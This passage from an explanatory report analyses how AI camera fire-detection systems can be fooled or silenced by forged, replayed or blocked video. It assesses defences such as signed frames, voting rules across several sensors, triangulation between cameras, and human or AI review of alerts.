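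In Peri and Wool's driving tests, the best attack succeeded 0.2% of the time and displayed a false stop sign for 0.2 seconds, while stopping the car would have taken about 2.5 seconds. Part of this protection would not work for fire detection. When an inserted patch had the wrong width, its rows shifted sideways and its colours changed. This made the stop sign unrecognisable, but a slanted plume of smoke still looks like a plume. Peri and Wool also assume that the attacker has no time to adapt each frame to the new width. That is reasonable at 20 frames per second but not for a camera that sends one picture a minute. Extra time doesn't help against a signed challenge, because the attacker lacks the private key.

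### When the video stops

Sometimes the video disappears. The Hacker News reports that in January 2017, ransomware infected 123 of the 187 recorders for Washington's street cameras. Each recorder served up to four cameras, and the infected ones recorded nothing between 12 and 15 January. Paganini's *Ransomware shutdown 70% of Washington DC CCTV ahead of President's inauguration* reports that the police chief said there was "no significant impact" overall. A fire detector that depended on those recorders would have had no video for days.

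The control room display must distinguish "no fire" from "no video". The software can start a timer whenever a valid new frame arrives and report a fault if the next one takes too long. For a camera that sends one picture a minute, a three-minute limit would tolerate two lost pictures. Where frames carry signed timestamps and counters, the timer should rely on them, because a recorder that repeats its last picture still appears to be sending video.

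Ordinary faults limit how strict these warnings can be. Mumcu and colleagues point out that a disrupted wireless connection looks almost the same as normal network trouble. In a network of 1,200 cameras that each work 99.5% of the time, an average of six are offline at any moment, and an attacker may hope that staff ignore a seventh. Staff should treat an offline camera as an unwatched area, whatever the cause. A wired connection at least removes the weakness that Mumcu and colleagues exploited.

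### A true recording of a false scene

A signature can reveal only changes made after the video is signed. In its FAQ, ONVIF promises proof that video is unaltered since it left the sensor, but its specification covers manipulation only after the video leaves the device. The camera hashes the video after compressing it, so malicious software inside the camera could change the picture before it is hashed, and the secure hardware would sign the altered video without the attacker having to steal the key. A camera that signs its video therefore still needs strong passwords and current software.

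A signature also cannot show that the scene is real. If someone places a screen showing a quiet warehouse in front of the lens, the camera will sign an accurate recording of the screen, with the right time, an unbroken chain of hashes and the correct answer to any challenge.

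## Checks by other sensors, other cameras and people

A camera can sign video of a screen placed in front of it, so a fire alarm also needs evidence from another source, such as a heat sensor, a camera on another hill or a person on site. Letting any one source raise the alarm makes it hard to hide a fire, while requiring them all to agree makes it hard to cause a false alarm. People who review alerts usually look at video from the same camera, so they can catch the detector's ordinary mistakes but may accept a convincing forgery as real.

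### Two sensors, two rules

Suppose a camera and a smoke detector each miss 5% of fires and each give a false alarm in 2% of the periods without one. Suppose also that their errors are independent. If either can raise the alarm alone, the system misses a fire only when both miss it:

misses = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

false alarms = 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96%.

If the alarm needs both, the result reverses:

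misses = 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

false alarms = 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%.

An attacker who controls what the camera reports can try to hide a fire by keeping the camera silent. Under the "either" rule the smoke detector still works, so the system misses 5% of fires, but under the "both" rule it misses all of them. The attacker can also try to cause a false alarm by making the camera report a fire. This always works under the "either" rule, but under the "both" rule it works only when the smoke detector also gives a false alarm, which is 2% of the time.

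| Rule | Misses, no attack | Misses, camera silenced | False alarms, no attack | False alarms, camera reports fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 5% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 5% | 3.96% | 100% |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 100% | 0.04% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 9.75% | 0.12% | 3.96% |

The last row adds a heat sensor with the same error rates. Its rule is the only one in the table that limits both attacks, because the camera alone can neither raise nor block the alarm.

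*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving sensors equal votes is best only if they are equally reliable and their errors are independent. The errors of fire sensors often aren't independent. *A multi-wavelength multi-task learning framework for risk-aware fire source classification* states that ordinary smoke detectors can't distinguish smoke from dust, cooking fumes or water vapour, and steam can also fool a camera. If steam deceives both sensors in 1% of periods, the "both" rule gives false alarms in at least 1% of periods, 25 times the calculated rate. Artificial fog could also deceive both sensors.

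Requiring two sensors to agree can prevent false alarms, but it can also cause the system to miss real events. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) reports that a motion sensor detected all 40 intrusions but also gave 39 false triggers. Requiring an ultrasonic distance sensor to agree removed every false trigger but reduced detection to 34 of 40 (85%). Combining the two sensors' confidence scores, instead of their yes-or-no answers, raised detection to 95% without bringing back the false triggers. The same trade-off applies to smoke and flame detection, though not with these percentages.

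### Heat, smoke and gas sensors

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MmodalFire*, recorded small indoor fires with a camera and several physical sensors at the same time. They made 65 recordings in two Chinese laboratories, using four materials from fire-detector standards and two harmless look-alikes. No single sensor responded strongly to every fire:

| Source | Smoke density | Temperature | Flame radiation |
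|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | Rises | Hardly changes | Low |
| Cotton rope | Rises slowly | Hardly changes | Low |
| Polyurethane foam | Rises sharply | Rises quickly | High |
| n-Heptane (a liquid fuel) | Hardly changes | Rises slowly | High |
| Dry-ice fog or water mist | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

In one test, a person walked through a room with dry-ice fog. The video model gave a fire probability of 0.58, enough for a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5, while the sensor model gave 0.03. In the first 30 seconds of a smouldering wood fire, when the smoke had not yet reached the ceiling, the video model detected the fire but the sensor model missed it, even at a threshold of 0.1. Requiring both models to detect a fire would have delayed this alarm.

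Models that combined video and sensor data got both cases right. The team's main combined model reached 97.0% accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Its reported recall rises from 97.4% at that threshold to 98.8% at 0.9, which is impossible on the same clips because raising the threshold can't increase the number of fires detected. Either the table contains an error or the team scored different clips at each threshold. The training and test clips also come from the same two laboratories.

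The experiments included a camera covered with black cloth, but no replayed or forged video. The combined model learned from genuine recordings how much to rely on each source, so its accuracy does not show which source would determine its output if an attacker replaced the video. A fixed rule, such as requiring two of three sources to agree, is less flexible, but its behaviour under attack is easier to calculate.

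Gas sensors can help distinguish a fire from something that only looks like one, because many fires produce carbon monoxide, while steam and a flame on a screen do not. But the gas has to reach the sensor, and some sensor networks are slow to report it. *Research on Fire Source Recognition and Fire Extinguishing Algorithms* cites a wireless sensor network by Zervas and colleagues that took roughly 10 to 13.5 minutes to report. A camera that had to wait for that network would lose its main advantage, which is speed.

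A thermal camera responds much faster. A screen playing a fire video is only slightly warm, so it should not look like a flame in a thermal image. In a wildlife study, *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), ordinary and thermal cameras made largely unrelated false detections of nests, and a program that compared the two identified 90% of the false detections. No such figure exists for staged fires, and a strong heat source can disrupt a thermal camera too.

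### A second camera

Two cameras in different places can locate a plume by triangulation. Suppose camera B stands 10 km east of camera A, and A records smoke to the north-east while B records it to the north-west. Lines drawn from the cameras in those directions cross 5 km east and 5 km north of A. Each camera is 7.1 km from that point, so a one-degree error in a camera's direction moves its line there by about 120 metres. Microsoft reports that ALERTCalifornia compares camera angles in this way to verify a fire's location before it sends an alert.

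A second camera covering the same area makes forgery harder. If an attacker inserts smoke into camera A's video, camera B should also show smoke somewhere along camera A's line of sight if the smoke were real. To deceive both, the attacker has to forge two views that agree on the plume's position and growth. If the attacker instead replays footage of a quiet hillside on camera A, camera B can still detect the real smoke.

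Camera A may be right about a fire even if camera B's view is empty, because a ridge may hide the fire or camera B may be facing another way. Two cameras on one tower offer less protection than two on separate hills, since one power failure or one intruder may affect both. If both cameras use the same CNN, a bank of fog can fool it in both views.

### What weather and satellites added to SmokeyNet

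Baldota, Ramaprasad and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal Wildland Fire Smoke Detection*, gave SmokeyNet weather readings along with its two images. For each image, they took air temperature, humidity, dew point and wind from the three nearest stations in the direction the camera faced. They fed these numbers into the network after the CNN and again after the LSTM. As a control, they trained another version with random numbers instead of weather. The results are averages over eight runs:

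| Model | Minutes to detection | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 4.70 | 80.1% | 90.4% | 68.0% |
| Images and random numbers | 4.88 | 79.5% | 89.4% | 67.5% |
| Images and weather | 3.66 | 80.0% | 87.1% | 71.1% |

Weather data made detection about a minute faster, while random numbers did not. But judging from the precision and recall, the false alarm rate rose from about 7% to 11%. Lowering the alarm threshold would have the same two effects, so part of the gain may have come from accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed fires. Recall varied by about four percentage points from run to run, so its three-point increase could be due to chance.

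*Firing Up Fire Detection Efforts with Deep Learning Models* (Bendjennat and Bruch, 2023) explains that the final version of the study reported a smaller gain in speed, 13.6% instead of 22%. That is roughly 40 seconds if the starting point was still 4.7 minutes. This version did improve accuracy. The team also tried combining separate predictions from SmokeyNet, a weather model and GOES weather satellites, which can detect heat from fires behind a ridge. The combination had no notable advantage over SmokeyNet alone, because both extra sources were weak signals.

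Neither result measures protection against an attacker. Dry, windy weather can make a fire more likely, but it does not show that one is burning. The weather readings also enter the same network as the picture, so a forged plume could still produce a high score. Comparing the readings with the video separately might be more useful. The system could warn that the video may be false if the stations report an east wind while the smoke drifts east, or heavy rain while the picture shows sunshine. Nobody appears to have tested this with a fire detector. Satellites are more likely to help against a long suppression attack, because a hidden fire keeps growing until it is large enough to detect from space.

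### Checking a camera's label against movement

In the November 2026 study *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider tests this kind of comparison by considering a port where a camera classifies approaching boats and radar measures how they move. An attacker can paint an uncrewed attack boat to look like a pleasure boat, but can't lower its measured speed without slowing it down.

Reifschneider first tried adversarial patches on pictures of the boats. The patches hid the boat from the camera's detector in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 tested configurations made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless. A simple presence check can catch a hidden boat because radar detects something where the camera detects nothing, but it can't catch a disguised boat because both sensors detect one.

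The remaining defence checks whether a boat moves as expected for its reported type. For pleasure boats, the system gave a warning if they approached the port faster than 10.9 knots. When a disguised boat came straight in at 15 or 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, this check caught 94% to 95% of attacks. Checking speed alone caught about 12%, since many ordinary pleasure boats go that fast. Using both checks gave false alarms for 4.9% of harmless boats overall and 12.3% of pleasure boats.

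The attacker could still avoid both checks by approaching at an angle. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line, the boat closed at only 10.1 knots, and the checks caught 27% of attacks. This approach is slower, and staying below the limit from 6 nautical miles away takes at least 31 minutes.

All the attacks were simulated, and ship-transponder tracks were used in place of radar data, so the rates are uncertain even for boats. They also don't measure how often a similar check would expose forged smoke. The presence check could in principle also work for fire. If a heat or smoke sensor reports a fire and the camera reports nothing, someone may be suppressing the camera's detections. The comparison is in one respect simpler for fire, because most fire detectors don't draw boxes around harmless objects. A plume that the CNN mistakes for steam therefore produces the same mismatch as a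 plume it fails to detect.

### What reviewers see

In the wildfire networks, a person usually checks an AI detection before anyone sends a crew. In 2023 the ALERTCalifornia system drew a red box around the suspicious area on an official's screen, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). Pano AI's chief executive, Sonia Kastner, told the public radio station WHQR (2026) that a person also reviews every one of the company's alerts. Pineda and Peterson (2026) report in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* that analysts in Arizona confirmed a detection in the Coconino National Forest wasn't a cloud or dust before they alerted the state, and that crews held the fire to 7 acres.

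Like the "both" rule, this review can stop a false alarm but can't catch a fire that the AI never flagged. If the AI finds 95% of fires and the reviewer confirms 95% of those, about 90% of all fires lead to a confirmed alarm.

The more alerts there are, the less carefully people can check each one. If each check takes 20 seconds, the roughly 100 alerts a day that DigitalPath's software produced in 2023 would take 33 minutes. The 39,700 daily false alarms in the earlier example of 1,200 cameras would take 221 hours, which is about 28 people working full eight-hour shifts.

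It is unclear what share of the alerts are real. In SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California*, CAL FIRE's Phillip SeLegue says the system alerted the agency to 3,600 fires in 2025. That is about ten a day, not the three estimated earlier. If the system still produces about 100 alerts a day, roughly nine in ten are not wildfires. SeLegue also says more than half came before a 911 call, which conflicts with his other figure for 2025, of 915 fires found before anyone reported them.

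The Californian programme is partly meant to reduce fatigue among the people who watch the screens, according to the California Wildfire & Forest Resilience Task Force's *CAL FIRE's and ALERTCalifornia's Fire Detection AI Program*. None of these accounts gives an error rate for the reviewers or measures their fatigue. The closest figure for smoke is from a comparison with SmokeyNet, in which three lab members missed about a quarter of the smoke images. Reifschneider cites a simulation of ordinary surveillance in which two-thirds of operators missed a conspicuous event in the area they were watching, and experienced operators did no better. Those operators were watching continuously, though, and checking a marked box is probably easier.

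### AI models as reviewers

General-purpose AI models, such as the six tested in *AI4Fire*, could review alerts faster than a person. Zhao and colleagues showed them 112 pictures with smoke and 84 without. When the models saw each picture alone, they detected smoke in 51% to 64% of the pictures that contained it. When they also saw an earlier smoke-free picture from the same camera, they detected it in 55% to 74%. The higher range comes from the first version of the test, in which the time between the two pictures varied.

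The models rarely reported smoke in clear pictures. Their false alarm rates were at most 2.4% without the earlier picture and at most 6.0% with it. They did worst on new fires. In the first ten minutes after smoke became visible, they found 25% to 50% of it without the earlier picture and 36% to 57% with it.

These models would be a poor choice for filtering out false alerts, because they would also reject many real ones. If a detector finds 95% of smoke images and the best model confirms 74%, only about 70% pass both stages, assuming independent errors. The models' low false alarm rates may also not hold for alerts, which show fog and dust far more often than ordinary clear pictures do. It would be safer to use such a model to decide which alerts a person checks first. Zhao and colleagues gave the models no examples or special training, so a model prepared for the task might do better.

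### The same false picture twice

A reviewer who sees only the attacker's video cannot check it independently. Suppose a reviewer correctly confirms 95% of alerts that show real smoke. If an attacker inserts footage of a real fire from somewhere else, the reviewer will probably confirm about 95% of the resulting alerts too. A reviewer who is better at recognising smoke would confirm more of these false alerts.

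Scientific American describes experts checking each AI detection against camera footage to rule out fog, dust and clouds. This can catch the CNN's mistakes, but it can't expose a convincing forgery in the same footage. Comparing the footage with an earlier reference picture has the same weakness, because an attacker who controls the feed can replace that picture too.

The reviewer needs evidence the attacker doesn't control, such as a view from another hill, a sensor reading or a call to someone nearby. Turning the camera can also help, because the view in a simple replay won't change to match the movement. However, an attacker who has compromised the camera's software may be able to imitate that change.

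### When sources disagree or video stops

When two sensors disagree, their combined output is weak evidence for or against a fire. With the error rates above, a report of fire multiplies the odds of a fire by 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, and the lack of a report multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.98 = 0.051. If one sensor reports a fire and the other doesn't, the odds are only 47.5 × 0.051 ≈ 2.4 times what they were. If an attacker may control one of the sensors, its report is even weaker evidence.

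A building can respond in two stages. A report from one sensor sends a person to look, and reports from two sensors sound the evacuation alarm. If nobody confirms within a few minutes that the area is safe, the alarm sounds anyway. In the two-sensor example, if an attacker silences the camera, the smoke detector still starts an investigation in 95% of fires. An attacker who makes the camera report a fire triggers an investigation, but causes an immediate evacuation only 2% of the time. The camera should never be able to cancel a smoke detector's alarm, because anyone who controls the video could then silence the detector.

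Abdelkader and colleagues note that when a source is missing, a system must adjust both the number of available reports and the number it requires. Suppose the camera fails in a system that needs two reports out of three. If the software treats the lost video as "no fire", both remaining sensors must report a fire, and the system misses 9.75% of fires. If it requires a report from only one of them, it misses 0.25% of fires but gives false alarms in 3.96% of periods.

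The lower requirement is the fail-safe choice because a fault then leaves people better protected, though with more false alarms. The same applies to video with a missing or invalid signature. A patrol or a neighbouring camera can cover the area in the meantime. Treating every lost picture as a fire would be too strict, since ordinary network faults would keep setting off the alarm.

Software can also count how often each sensor disagrees with the sensors' joint decision and exclude those that disagree too often, as in systems that *A Message Passing Approach for Decision Fusion in Adversarial Multi-Sensor Networks* (2017) describes. This could expose a camera that keeps reporting false fires, but not one that an attacker plans to silence during a single real fire, because that camera agrees with all the others on every quiet day.

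More sensors help only if the attacker can't control most of them. Suppose half the sensors in a large network reverse every report and the system doesn't know which ones. A randomly chosen sensor then reports a fire half the time whether or not there is one:

with a fire: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5

without a fire: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.5.

*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) calls such a system blind. A system of several cameras on one recorder can become blind in this sense after a single break-in.

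### Repeated false alarms

Patrick Roberts of the research organisation RAND told Pineda and Peterson that false alarms take up time and attention. In fire season, the same staff also have to deal with real fires. Dumitru and Spînu consider their detector "practically unusable" without its filters.

People judge an alarm by how often earlier ones were real. If a warehouse has one real fire in five years and one false alarm a month, 1 alarm in 61 is real. With one false alarm a day, about 1 in 1,800 is real, and a guard who assumes every alarm is false will almost always be right. CICLOPE's operators have already lost confidence in its alerts without any attacker, and someone who can trigger false alarms could deliberately cause the same loss of confidence before starting a fire.

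Exclusion areas like those in Pano AI's system create a similar risk, because an attacker could trigger false alarms in one part of the picture until staff exclude it, and then start a fire there. Any exclusion should be small and expire automatically, and another sensor should cover the area until it does. Staff should record the cause of each false alarm. A series of false alarms without a plausible cause, such as fog or a known chimney, is a reason to inspect the camera and its network before raising the threshold.
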